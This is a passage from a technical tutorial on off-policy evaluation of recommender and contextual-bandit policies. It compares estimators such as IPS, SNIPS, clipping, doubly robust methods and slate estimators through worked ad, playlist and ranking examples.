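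If the same logging policy produced many logs of the same size, an estimator's results would vary from log to log. Its *bias* is the difference between the average of these estimates and the true value, and its *variance* measures how widely they scatter. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Mean squared error, the usual measure of overall error, is the squared bias plus the variance.

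### Two ads

Suppose a website chooses randomly between two ads, with the same probabilities for every visitor. Its operators have logged 10,000 impressions and want to know how well a policy that mostly shows ad B would do.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity under the logging policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Impressions | 8,900 | 1,100 |
| Clicks | 445 | 88 |
| Observed click rate | 5% | 8% |
| Probability under the target policy | 0.2 | 0.8 |
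| Importance weight | 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 | 0.8/0.1 = 8 |

The current policy earned 533 clicks, a rate of 5.33%. The observed click rates imply a value of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 8% = 7.4% for the target policy. With two ads and no context, this calculation is enough. The 7.4% serves as a check on methods that also work when no two records share the same context.

Ad B appeared 1,100 times, although its propensity implies about 1,000. Chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand logs, so a team with real data should check that its recorded propensities are correct. Here, the gap makes the differences between estimators easier to see.

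### Replay

*Replay* imitates a live run. An analyst goes through the log, works out which action $\tilde a_i$ the target policy would have picked in each record $i$, and keeps the record only if the logged action $a_i$ is the same. The estimate is the average reward $r_i$ of the kept records:

$$\hat V_{\text{replay}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1[a_i=\tilde a_i]\,r_i}{\sum_i \mathbf 1[a_i=\tilde a_i]}.$$

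Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, prove that replay is unbiased if the logging policy picks uniformly at random and the log is long enough to supply the desired number of matches. With $K$ actions, each record has a 1/$K$ chance of matching, whichever action the target policy picks, so the kept records resemble those of a live run. Replay therefore uses only about 1/$K$ of the log, which was about one record in twenty for Yahoo's news page, where there were about 20 articles to choose from at any moment. Over ten days in November 2009, the replayed click rates came very close to those of a live policy, both for individual articles and for each day overall.

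Replay also works for algorithms that learn as they go, because the analyst can feed them each kept record as their next experience. However, the estimate from a single run can be far from the algorithm's expected reward, even with a long log. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that, depending on its first visitor, repeats either a perfect action or a useless one forever. Its expected reward is 0.5 per visitor, but every run gives either 1 or 0.

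The simple version fails when propensities are uneven. If the analyst draws an ad for each record with the target policy's probabilities and keeps the matches, about 1,780 records of A and 880 of B remain. Ad A still makes up two thirds of the sample, and the estimate is 6.0%. *Rejection sampling* corrects this by keeping each record with a probability proportional to its importance weight. To get these probabilities, the analyst divides the weights by the largest one, 8, and so keeps every record of B and one in 36 of A. That leaves about 1,347 records with 100 clicks and an estimate of about 7.45%, but it discards more than 8,600 records.

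### The direct method

The *direct method* replaces the recorded rewards with predictions. Analysts fit a reward model $\hat r(x,a)$ to the log and average its predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

This method requires no propensities and produces an estimate even for ads the site has never shown, but the estimate is only as good as the model. If the model predicts each ad's observed click rate, the estimate is 7.4%. If it wrongly predicts 5% for both ads, the estimate is 5%, which is below the current policy's 5.33%. The bias is the model's average error over the target policy's actions, which here is 0.8 × (5% − 8%) = −2.4 percentage points.

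Such errors are likely because a model fitted to a log learns most about the actions the logging policy favoured. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, note that analysts usually fit the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be inaccurate for the actions that policy would choose. More data may not help, because a straight-line model of a curved relationship stays wrong however many records it is fitted to, as Agarwal and Kakade (2019) explain in their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*.

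The direct method's estimates vary little from sample to sample, which can make them look more trustworthy than they are. Dudík and colleagues tested the method on 1.2 million page views from a large website that had randomised whether a web link, a news item or film information appeared at the top of its search results. They first estimated the value of the logging policy itself, which they already knew. The direct method's estimate was 21% too high, but its estimates varied by only about 1% across ten separate subsets of the data.

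### Inverse propensity scoring

*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) is the standard name for averaging the recorded rewards after multiplying each by its importance weight, written $w_i$ for record $i$:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,r_i.$$

In the example, a click on A counts as 0.22 of a click and a click on B counts as 8. The weighted total is 98.9 + 704 = 802.9 clicks, so the estimate is 8.03%.

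The proof that IPS is unbiased is short. In context $x$, the logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, and the average reward is then $q(x,a)$. The expected contribution of a record is therefore

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a).$$

The propensities cancel, leaving the target policy's average reward in that context. Averaging this reward over contexts gives the policy's value. This argument requires coverage, correct propensities and no confounding, but no assumptions about how rewards depend on contexts and actions.

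The weakness of IPS is its variance. Agarwal and Kakade derive

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IPS}})=\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E\big[w^2\sigma^2(x,a)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big[w\,q(x,a)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2(x,a)$ is the variance of the reward for a given context and action. Both terms grow with the square of the weights. If the true click rates are 5% and 8%, the standard error in the example is 0.71 percentage points. A live run of the target policy with 10,000 impressions would have a standard error of 0.26 points, so IPS needs more than seven times as many records for the same precision.

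About 93% of the variance comes from the first term, which reflects the randomness of individual clicks. The log should contain only about 80 clicks on B, and each counts eight times. Better formulas can reduce the second term without adding bias, but they can't make up for having so few clicks.

### Self-normalisation

The log gives reason to suspect that 8.03% is too high. The importance weights should average 1 in expectation, but here they average 1.078 because B appeared more often than its propensity implies. In effect, IPS counts B as 88% of the target policy's impressions and A as 20%, for a total of 108%.

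*Self-normalised* IPS (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\frac{802.9}{10{,}777.8}=7.45\%.$$

The two shares now add up to 100%, but B's share is still 82% rather than 80%, which explains the small remaining difference from 7.4%. Dividing by a random quantity introduces some bias, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/$n$, faster than the standard error.

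A SNIPS estimate always stays within the range of the observed rewards because it is a weighted average of them, but an IPS estimate can fall outside that range. In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) show that this can badly mislead a search for the best policy, a problem they call *propensity overfitting*. In a version of their example, there are 100 kinds of user and 100 items. The right item earns a reward of 2 and any other earns 1, and the logging policy picks at random. If each kind of user appears at most once in the log, a policy that copies every logged choice has a weight of 100 on every record. IPS then estimates its value at 100 or more, although no reward exceeds 2.

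IPS estimates also depend on how analysts code the reward. Suppose the website scores a click as 0 and a missing click as −1, instead of 1 and 0. Every policy's value should fall by 1. But the IPS estimate becomes −0.9975, which corresponds to a click rate of 0.25%, compared with 8.03% under the original coding. SNIPS gives 7.45% under either coding.

Self-normalisation does not fix missing coverage. In the invented shop where the target policy shows 10% of visitors a product that is absent from the logs, the weights average 0.9 in expectation. SNIPS therefore raises the estimate from 2.2% to 2.4%, as if that product would do as well as the others on average. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) warns that searching for the highest SNIPS estimate can favour policies that move away from the logged actions, because avoiding those actions shrinks the denominator.

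### Clipping

*Clipping* attacks the variance directly by limiting each weight to a maximum $M$:

$$\hat V_{\text{clip}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min(w_i,M)\,r_i.$$

With $M=4$, a click on B counts as 4 instead of 8. The estimate falls to (98.9 + 352)/10,000 = 4.5%, and the standard error halves to 0.36 points. But the estimate is now below the current policy's 5.33%, so a team relying on it would reject a policy that is about two percentage points better.

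When rewards can't be negative, the bias from clipping can only lower an estimate, and it lowers it most for policies that often take actions the logging policy rarely took. The current policy's own weights all equal 1, so clipping at 4 leaves its estimate unchanged. Clipping therefore favours policies that resemble the one already in use. This is a serious drawback when searching for improvements, though some teams may welcome the caution.

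Clipping can still be worthwhile when there is little data. In the example, clipping at 4 gives a bias of −3.2 points regardless of the log's size, while the variance of IPS shrinks as records are added. Clipping therefore has a lower mean squared error than IPS only below about 370 records. A fixed limit that reduces error in a small log can increase it in a large one.

Some variants treat weights above the limit differently. Bottou and colleagues set large weights to zero, which would give an estimate of 1.0% here. The SWITCH estimator of Wang, Agarwal and Dudík uses a reward model for actions whose weights are too large. With a limit of 4, SWITCH gives 7.4% if the model predicts B's click rate correctly and 5.0% if it predicts 5%. Normalising the clipped weights gives 7.1%, much closer to the true value than clipping alone, because it restores most of B's share.

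### Doubly robust estimation

The *doubly robust* (DR) estimator starts from the direct method and uses weighted records to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

With the reward model that wrongly predicts 5% for both ads, the direct part of the estimate is 5%. For ad A, the model predicts 445 clicks, which matches the log, so no correction is needed. For ad B, it predicts 55 clicks from 1,100 impressions, but the log has 88. Each of the 33 extra clicks counts eight times, which adds 264/10,000, or 2.64 percentage points. The doubly robust estimate is therefore 7.64%.

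The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of its two models, for propensities or for rewards, has to be right. If the propensities are right, the correction is an IPS estimate of the reward model's average error, which is unbiased by the proof above. Adding it to the direct estimate cancels the reward model's bias, however large. If the reward model is right, the direct estimate is already correct, and the differences $r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)$ average zero for every action in every context, so the correction also averages zero whatever the weights are.

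Suppose an analyst wrongly believes that the site chose between the ads by coin flip. The weights become 0.4 and 1.6, and IPS gives 3.2%. The doubly robust estimate is still 7.4% if the reward model predicts 5% for A and 8% for B. With both the wrong propensities and the wrong reward model, the doubly robust estimate is 5.5%, only slightly better than the direct method's estimate.

Dudík and colleagues give the exact bias when both models contain errors. If $\hat\pi_0$ is the propensity the analyst uses, the bias is

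$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\!\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)}\right)\big(\hat r(x,a)-q(x,a)\big)\right].$$

The errors in the weights and the predicted rewards multiply, so the estimate can be accurate even if neither model is exact. If each is off by 10%, the estimate is off by about 1%.

These results assume that analysts fit the reward model on data separate from the evaluation records. A flexible model fitted to those records will match their random noise, which makes the corrections too small. The usual solution, which Agarwal and Kakade describe, is to split the log in half, fit a model on each half, use each model to evaluate the policy on the other half, and average the two results.

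A good reward model also lowers the variance, because the large weights then multiply small errors instead of full rewards. In the two-ad example, however, even a perfect model reduces the standard error only from 0.71 to 0.69 points, because it can't predict which individual visitors will click. A very bad model that predicts a click rate of 50% for both ads leaves the estimator unbiased but raises its standard error to 1.20 points.

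Dudík and colleagues turned nine public classification datasets into logs by hiding the outcome of every action but one, and doubly robust estimates had lower errors than IPS. When they estimated the average number of visits to an internet portal, the doubly robust method reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average. But on the search data, it underestimated the logging policy's value by 2.6%, while IPS came within 0.5%. They suspect that the reward model was too inaccurate to help much and that the site had recorded some propensities imprecisely.

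### Control variates

Self-normalisation and doubly robust estimation both use a *control variate*, a random quantity that has a known true average and tends to rise and fall with the estimate. For example, if pensioners favour one party and a pollster's sample contains too many of them, the pollster knows which way to adjust the result. In OPE, the control variate is the average weight, $\bar w$, whose true average is 1.

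SNIPS divides by the average weight, so it uses it as a *multiplicative* control variate. An *additive* one subtracts a multiple of the excess:

$$\hat V_{\beta}=\hat V_{\text{IPS}}-\beta(\bar w-1)=\beta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(r_i-\beta).$$

The number $\beta$ is called the baseline. The right-hand side is the doubly robust formula with a reward model that predicts $\beta$ for everything, so the model that gave both ads 5% was an additive control variate with a baseline of 5%. Any baseline fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, derived the one that minimises the variance:

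$$\beta^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,wr)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}=\frac{\mathbb E[w^2r]-\mathbb E[wr]}{\mathbb E[w^2]-1}.$$

For the two ads, this is about 8.1%, which is close to B's click rate because B has the large weights. Subtracting 0.081 × 0.078 from 8.03% gives 7.40%.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, settled how the two kinds compare in large samples. They prove that SNIPS behaves almost exactly like an additive correction whose baseline is the target policy's own value. In the example that correction gives 7.453%, against 7.450% for SNIPS. The two estimates differ only by a product of two small sampling errors, which becomes negligible as the log grows. Since the policy's value is usually not the best baseline, SNIPS has a higher variance than the best additive correction, and the difference is

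$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)\,\big(V(\pi)-\beta^*\big)^2}{n}.$$

The proof assumes independent records and limits on the size of rewards and weights.

How much this matters depends on the rewards of the heavily weighted actions. For the two ads, the best baseline of 8.1% is close to the policy's value of 7.4%, and the variances differ by less than 0.1%. The gap is much larger for the streaming service, where users play the popular programme 90% of the time and the unpopular one 10%. Suppose the logging policy shows the unpopular programme to 1% of users and the target policy shows it to 20%. The target policy's value is then 74%, but the best baseline is only 6.6%. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.65 percentage points with that baseline, 0.66 for plain IPS and 1.44 for SNIPS.

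Self-normalisation makes the estimate worse here because the unpopular programme has a weight of 20 but rarely earns a reward. Chance variation in how often it appears hardly changes the weighted sum of rewards but greatly changes the sum of the weights. Less extreme cases occur in the simulations of *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), where self-normalisation reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, made no real difference in others, and slightly increased it in a few.

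In practice, analysts must estimate $\beta^*$ from the log. Using the same records to estimate both $\beta^*$ and the policy's value introduces a bias of order $1/n$, the same order as the bias of SNIPS. Splitting the log removes this bias. In the simulations of Gupta and colleagues, the additive correction had the lowest error throughout, lower even than a doubly robust estimator with a full reward model. On real ZOZOTOWN logs, the differences were small. The average relative error was 12.8% for IPS, 11.4% for doubly robust estimation, 11.1% for SNIPS and 10.8% for the additive correction. The results of the last three varied by almost 4 percentage points between runs, so the data don't clearly show which of them is most accurate.

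### Estimating a difference directly

A team deciding whether to replace a policy mostly needs to know the uplift. If the same log serves to estimate both policies' values, the two estimates share much of their noise, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, turn this into a family of paired estimators. For policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the IPS version is

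$$\hat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi_1(a_i\mid x_i)-\pi_2(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

Suppose the website is choosing between showing B to 80% of visitors and showing it to 70%. The IPS estimates of the two policies' values are 8.03% and 7.64%, with standard errors of 0.71 and 0.63 points. Judged separately, these estimates are too imprecise to show which policy is better. In the paired formula, a click on B counts as 8 − 7 = 1 and a click on A as 0.22 − 0.33 = −0.11. The estimated difference is 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.09. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.95, about ten times as large.

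Plain subtraction also gives 0.39 points, so pairing changes only the uncertainty unless the analyst adds a baseline. The best baseline here is 7.7%, which changes the estimate to 0.30 points, the difference that the observed click rates imply.

The gain follows from the formula for the variance of a difference,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_1-\hat V_2)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_1)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_2)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat V_1,\hat V_2).$$

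The estimated difference between two policies' values, $\hat V_1 - \hat V_2$, is more precise than $\hat V_1$ alone when twice the covariance of the two estimates exceeds the variance of $\hat V_2$. Similar policies usually meet this condition. When two policies never choose the same action, the estimate of their difference is less certain than the estimate of either value.

Jeunen and Ustimenko simulated two policies that choose continuous settings and whose true values differ by 0.005. The policies' separate confidence intervals overlapped in every case they considered, while the paired estimators could detect the difference. They also trained policies for a short-video platform with over 160 million monthly users. In two-week live tests, training on the paired estimate improved the reward by 0.14% to 0.32%, compared with 0.04% to 0.27% for training on ordinary SNIPS. These ranges overlap,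 so the live tests don't show that paired training produced a better policy.

### Choosing an estimator

The next table assumes that the ads' true click rates are 5% and 8%. It gives each estimator's result for the example log, and its bias and standard error over many logs of 10,000 records, in percentage points.

| Estimator | Estimate | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with rejection sampling | about 7.45% | about 0 | 0.74 |
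| Direct method, using observed click rates | 7.40% | about 0 | 0.69 |
| Direct method, predicting 5% for both ads | 5.00% | −2.40 | 0 |
| IPS | 8.03% | 0 | 0.71 |
| SNIPS | 7.45% | about 0 | 0.69 |
| IPS with weights clipped at 4 | 4.51% | −3.20 | 0.36 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 5% for both ads | 7.64% | 0 | 0.69 |
| IPS with the best additive baseline | 7.40% | about 0 | 0.69 |

Only the two estimators with the smallest standard errors would lead the team to reject the better policy. The others are nearly tied, so their ranking in a single log depends mostly on chance.

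Replay is the natural choice for an algorithm that learns during use, if the log is large, has few actions and is close to uniformly random. For a fixed policy, it has little advantage over weighting, which uses every record.

The direct method is attractive when propensities are missing or when coverage is so thin that weighting would depend on a handful of records. It remains common partly because it can be more stable than IPS, according to *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (2025), although well-tuned methods based on IPS usually find better policies. Its users need an independent reason to trust the reward model.

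IPS suits logs with exact propensities and moderate weights. It is simple to compute and audit, and it needs no model of rewards. Agarwal and Kakade cite a proof that, under certain conditions and with no knowledge of the rewards, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of IPS by more than a constant factor. Any larger improvement therefore requires knowledge about rewards, usually in the form of a model.

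SNIPS has no settings to tune and works well on small logs. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found it more effective than clipping. Jeunen and Gupta consider SNIPS a convenient default for very small samples, but recommend the additive correction once a modest amount of data is available. Their advice seems sound, since the correction requires only a few extra sums and avoids failures like the one at the streaming service. Clipping is best for small logs with a few very large weights, and a team that uses it should check whether a higher limit would reverse the decision.

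Doubly robust estimation has the broadest support. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), which brought it to contextual bandits, concluded that it "virtually always improves" on IPS. Later results with poor reward models have weakened that claim, but *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes it as a default choice in many studies. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) uses it as the main estimator even for a nearly uniform log with known propensities, where IPS would also be unbiased. The paper rejects the direct method because the results would depend on a model. The extra work of fitting a reward model is most worthwhile when the context predicts rewards well, or when analysts have to estimate the propensities, since an accurate reward model can compensate for errors in them.

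The doubly robust estimator does not correct for confounding by unrecorded variables. In the hospital example where the records omit severity, neither the treatment model nor the outcome model can account for it, so IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator all give an estimated mortality of 33% under "treat everyone", when the true figure is 22.5%.

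## Ranked lists and large catalogues

Most recommenders show an ordered list of several items, called a *slate*. The formulas for single decisions still hold if each possible list counts as one action, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order 10 of 100 items. Suppose the logging policy picks lists uniformly at random and the target policy always shows one particular list. A log of a billion lists would then have about one chance in 60 billion of containing that list, so IPS would almost certainly estimate the target policy's value at zero.

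Matching lists can be rare even when each slot has few options. Suppose a page has ten slots with two possible items for each, and the logging policy flips a coin for every slot. A target policy that always picks the first item in each slot matches, on average, one logged list in 1,024, and that list gets a weight of 1,024. To use the other 1,023 lists, analysts have to assume something about how people respond to lists.

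### Treating each position separately

The simplest assumption is that the reward at a position depends only on the user, the item and the position, and not on the other items in the list. Each position then becomes a decision of its own, and the estimator is

$$\hat V_{\text{position}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\pi(a_{ik}\text{ at }k\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_{ik}\text{ at }k\mid x_i)}\,r_{ik},$$

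where $a_{ik}$ is the item at position $k$ of list $i$ and $r_{ik}$ is its reward. With 100 items and ten positions, there are only 1,000 item–position pairs. A million random lists contain each pair about 10,000 times, and no weight exceeds 100.

This assumption fails for music. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (McInerney, Brost and colleagues, 2020) reports that listeners to playlists on a large streaming service skipped 41% of tracks overall, but 78% of tracks that followed a skip and 21% of tracks that followed one they had played.

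An example shows the resulting bias. Suppose half of all logged playlists open with a good track, which 80% of listeners play, and half with a poor one, which 20% play. The second track is always the same. Listeners play it 70% of the time if they played the first track and 20% of the time if they skipped it, so its overall play rate in the log is 45%. A new policy that always opens with the good track would raise this to 60%. The position-based estimator gives the second track a weight of 1, because both policies always put it there, so it still predicts 45%, and more data would not correct the error.

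### Letting earlier items matter

A weaker assumption is that users work down the list, so that the reward at a position may depend on the items above it but not on those below. The weight for position $k$ is then the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of showing the first $k$ items in that order:

$$w_k=\frac{\pi(a_1,\dots,a_k\mid x)}{\pi_0(a_1,\dots,a_k\mid x)}.$$

In the playlist example, second tracks that follow a good opening get a weight of 2 and the others get 0, so the estimate is the correct 60%. But the weights grow down the list, and at the last position they equal the whole-list weights. McInerney and colleagues limit this by rescaling the weights at each position to average 1. They also look back over fewer tracks when a longer history would leave too little effective data.

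They checked the estimators against a six-week live test in 2019, in which about four million users heard playlists shuffled in one of four ways. They used logs from the purely random shuffle to estimate how many of the first ten tracks listeners would not skip under each policy. The typical error was 1.89 tracks for whole-list IPS, 0.26 for the position-based estimator and 0.19 for their own method. The position-based estimator hardly improved with 100 times as much data, which suggests that its error came from bias rather than noise.

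Even the smallest of these errors is large for a team choosing between shuffles. The live averages ranged from 5.86 unskipped tracks for the random shuffle to 6.09 for the best one, a difference of only 0.23 tracks. With logs from a shuffle that favoured popular tracks, the sequential method's error doubled to 0.39.

The sequential assumption also fails on pages where users see all the items at once. A cheaper camera in fifth place can stop people from clicking the one in first place, and weights that ignore lower positions can't account for this effect.

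### When only the whole list earns a reward

Sometimes the log records one reward per list, such as whether the visitor bought anything. The *pseudoinverse estimator* assumes that this reward is a sum of separate contributions, one from each item in its position. Analysts don't observe the contributions, but they can work them out by linear regression, because different lists combine the same item–position pairs in different ways. If $\mathbf 1_A$ is a vector of 1,000 zeros and ones that marks which pairs list $A$ contains, the weight of a logged list is

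$$w(x,A)=\mathbb E_{\pi}[\mathbf 1_{A'}\mid x]^{\top}\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\mathbf 1_{A'}\mathbf 1_{A'}^{\top}\mid x]^{\dagger}\;\mathbf 1_A.$$

The first factor records how often the target policy would use each pair. The second corrects for how often the logging policy showed pairs together. It is a generalised matrix inverse, which gives the method its name.

If the logging policy fills each slot independently, the formula reduces to the sum of the single-slot weights minus $K-1$. On the page with ten coin flips, a list that matches the target policy in $m$ slots gets a weight of $2m-9$, which lies between −9 and 11. Every list now has a nonzero weight, and the average squared weight falls from 1,024 to 11.

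Additivity fails when items substitute for one another. Suppose a page has two slots, each filled with a phone or a filler item at the flip of a coin, and 6% of visitors buy a phone if the page shows at least one. A target policy that always shows two phones would also sell to 6% of visitors. The pseudoinverse estimator weights pages with two phones by 3, pages with one by 1 and pages with none by −1, so its estimate is 7.5%. This is too high because it counts extra sales for the second phone that the first would have made anyway. If items complement each other, the estimate can be too low.

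When the log records a reward for each item, adding those rewards together before the analysis wastes information. In a special case that McInerney and colleagues could compute on the streaming data, the pseudoinverse estimator and the position-based estimator each had an error of 0.74 tracks, compared with 0.29 for the sequential method.

### How the errors change with list length

A stronger assumption lowers the variance but raises the risk of bias, so the best choice depends on the length of the list and the amount of data. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Iguchi and Kishimoto, 2026) measures this in simulations where users browse differently from one another. The next table gives the mean squared errors with 8,000 logged lists.

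| Estimator | 4 positions | 8 positions | 14 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-list IPS | 0.04 | 5.5 | 797 |
| Position-based | 2.4 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Earlier items matter | 0.6 | 2.0 | 53 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.17 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Adaptive weights with a reward model | 0.02 | 0.4 | 6.6 |

Whole-list IPS beats every method with a fixed assumption about browsing when lists have four positions, but it is useless when they have 14. With 14 positions, the position-based estimator has a variance of only 0.006 but a mean squared error of 18, so a confidence interval based only on its variance would be narrow and far from the true value. With eight positions, the position-based estimator's error stays near 7.8 as the log grows from 1,000 to 32,000 lists, while the error of whole-list IPS falls from 45 to 1.4.

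The adaptive methods in the last two rows learn from the log which positions influence each reward for each kind of user, and include only the items in those positions in the weight. The last method adds a doubly robust correction. Its advantage was measured in a simulator with six possible browsing patterns, and the method chose among the same six. Real users may follow none of them. The simulated lists were also easy by commercial standards, since each of the 14 positions had three candidates, which makes about 4.8 million possible lists.

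### Rankers that never randomise

Many production rankers always show the same list in the same context. Whole-list and position-based weights then fail wherever the new policy orders items differently, because the logs contain no examples of that ordering. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, instead use the randomness in users' clicks. Their weight is the probability that a user would click an item under the new policy, divided by the probability under the old one.

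In one example, the old policy always shows three items in the same order, and users click them 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Under a new policy that varies the order, the click probabilities would be 55%, 39% and 48%. A logged purchase that followed a click on the third item therefore gets a weight of 0.48/0.20 = 2.4 in the estimate of the new policy's value. The estimate is unbiased if the click probabilities are right and if what happens after a click depends only on the user and the item.

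If the reward is the click itself, the method's weighted sum only reproduces the click model's prediction for the new policy, as in the direct method. The click model must also predict how users would respond to items in positions where those users never saw them. In simulations, the method had much less bias than the older estimators when logging was fully deterministic. On video data from KuaiRec, where a list showed only six of ten videos, some bias remained because users could not click on videos that the old policy left out.

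### Discounted cumulative gain

*Discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) is one of the most common metrics in recommendation research. It adds up the relevance of the items in a ranking, weighting the item at position $k$ by a discount that is usually $1/\log_2(k+1)$. This weight is 1 at position 1, 0.5 at position 3 and 0.29 at position 10. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2024), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, worked out when this sum is an unbiased estimate of a policy's value.

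Let $v(k)$ be the probability that a user looks at position $k$, and let $k'_{ia}$ be the position the new policy would give item $a$ in context $i$. Their version is

$$\hat V_{\text{DCG}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K r_{ik}\,\frac{v(k'_{ia_{ik}})}{v(k)}.$$

If every user sees the first position and one in five sees the tenth, a click on an item in tenth position counts as five clicks when the new policy would put that item first. This is importance weighting that uses the probability of a user seeing each position instead of the probability of the logging policy choosing each action, so it works even for a deterministic ranker.

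It requires five assumptions. First, rewards in one session must not depend on what users saw in other sessions. Second, the chance of viewing an item must depend only on its position. Third, the reward for an item must not depend on its neighbours. Fourth, the chance of a click must equal the item's quality for that user multiplied by the chance that the user views it. Fifth, the old policy must have given some exposure to every item the new one would show. The third assumption fails for playlists. The fourth is stricter than what the position-based estimator assumes, which lets an item's appeal vary between positions in any way.

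The usual textbook metric generally fails to meet even these conditions. It uses an assumed logarithmic discount instead of data on how far users scroll, and researchers often apply it to raw clicks without correcting for click position.

Researchers also tend to normalise DCG by dividing each user's score by the best score any ranking could have achieved for that user. This can reverse the order of two systems, as Jeunen and colleagues prove with an example much like this one. Item A earns 1 from each of two users, while item B earns nothing from the first and 3 from the second. A system that always shows A has an average DCG of 1, and one that always shows B has 1.5. The best possible scores for the two users are 1 and 3, so after normalisation the first system averages (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67 and the second (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50. Normalising gives each user the same maximum score, but users don't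 contribute equally to a company's revenue. Researchers also can't determine the best possible ranking from logs.

Jeunen and colleagues compared both metrics with a week of live results from over 40 million users of a short-video platform, correlating each policy's daily metric with its daily online reward per session. On the main feed, with likes and similar signals as the reward, the corrected DCG had correlations of 0.98 for the old policy and 0.91 for the new one. With completed views as the reward, these fell to 0.70 and 0.17. The researchers suspect that watching a video depends heavily on the rest of the feed. The normalised metric correlated negatively with the reward in all eight comparisons, probably because long sessions bring more likes but also leave more room for an imperfect ranking.

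These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Each correlation uses at most seven daily points from one week, and a metric can track daily changes in a policy's performance without showing which of two policies is better.

A second analysis addressed that question with 20 comparisons (four kinds of reward on each of five days) in which the new system had clearly won the live test. Both metrics correctly favoured the new system in all 20, and DCG reached statistical significance more often over a wide range of clipping limits. All 20 comparisons came from one successful change on one feed. A metric that favoured every new system would have done just as well on direction, so the test provides little evidence about whether DCG can detect a bad policy.

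### Sharing evidence between similar items

A large catalogue causes trouble even when the page shows a single item, because the log may contain only a few examples of each. One remedy is to sort items into groups and compute the weights for groups:

$$w(x,g)=\frac{\sum_{a\in g}\pi(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a\in g}\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

Suppose a shop has 1,000 items in 20 equal groups, its logging policy picks items uniformly at random, and the target policy always shows one particular running shoe. Weighting by item uses only the records that show that shoe, each with a weight of 1,000. Weighting by group uses every record that shows an item from the shoe's group, each with a weight of 20, so about 50 times as many records count.

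The estimate is unbiased if all items in a group earn the same average reward in a given context. If a shoe draws clicks 5% of the time and its group averages 2%, the estimate is 2%. Grouping hides any gain from choosing better items within a group, which may be what a new ranker is meant to achieve. In 2022, Yuta Saito and Thorsten Joachims published a more flexible version that replaces groups with an *embedding*, a set of features such as category, brand and price. It assumes an item affects the reward only through those features.

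### Candidate generators that propose new items

Platforms with millions of items usually recommend in two stages. A fast *candidate generator* first picks perhaps 50 items, and a slower ranker then chooses among them or puts them in order. Engineers often judge a generator by how many relevant items it retrieves, which ignores what the ranker does with them. In a small constructed example in *CASP*, choosing the generator by its score alone gave a value of 0.21, while judging both stages together gave 0.85.

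Off-policy evaluation can be used to evaluate both stages together, but a new generator proposes items that the old one never passed to the second stage, so the logged data don't cover them. IPS counts their rewards as zero, and the doubly robust estimator relies entirely on the reward model for them. In the Amazon study *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to improve on these estimators.

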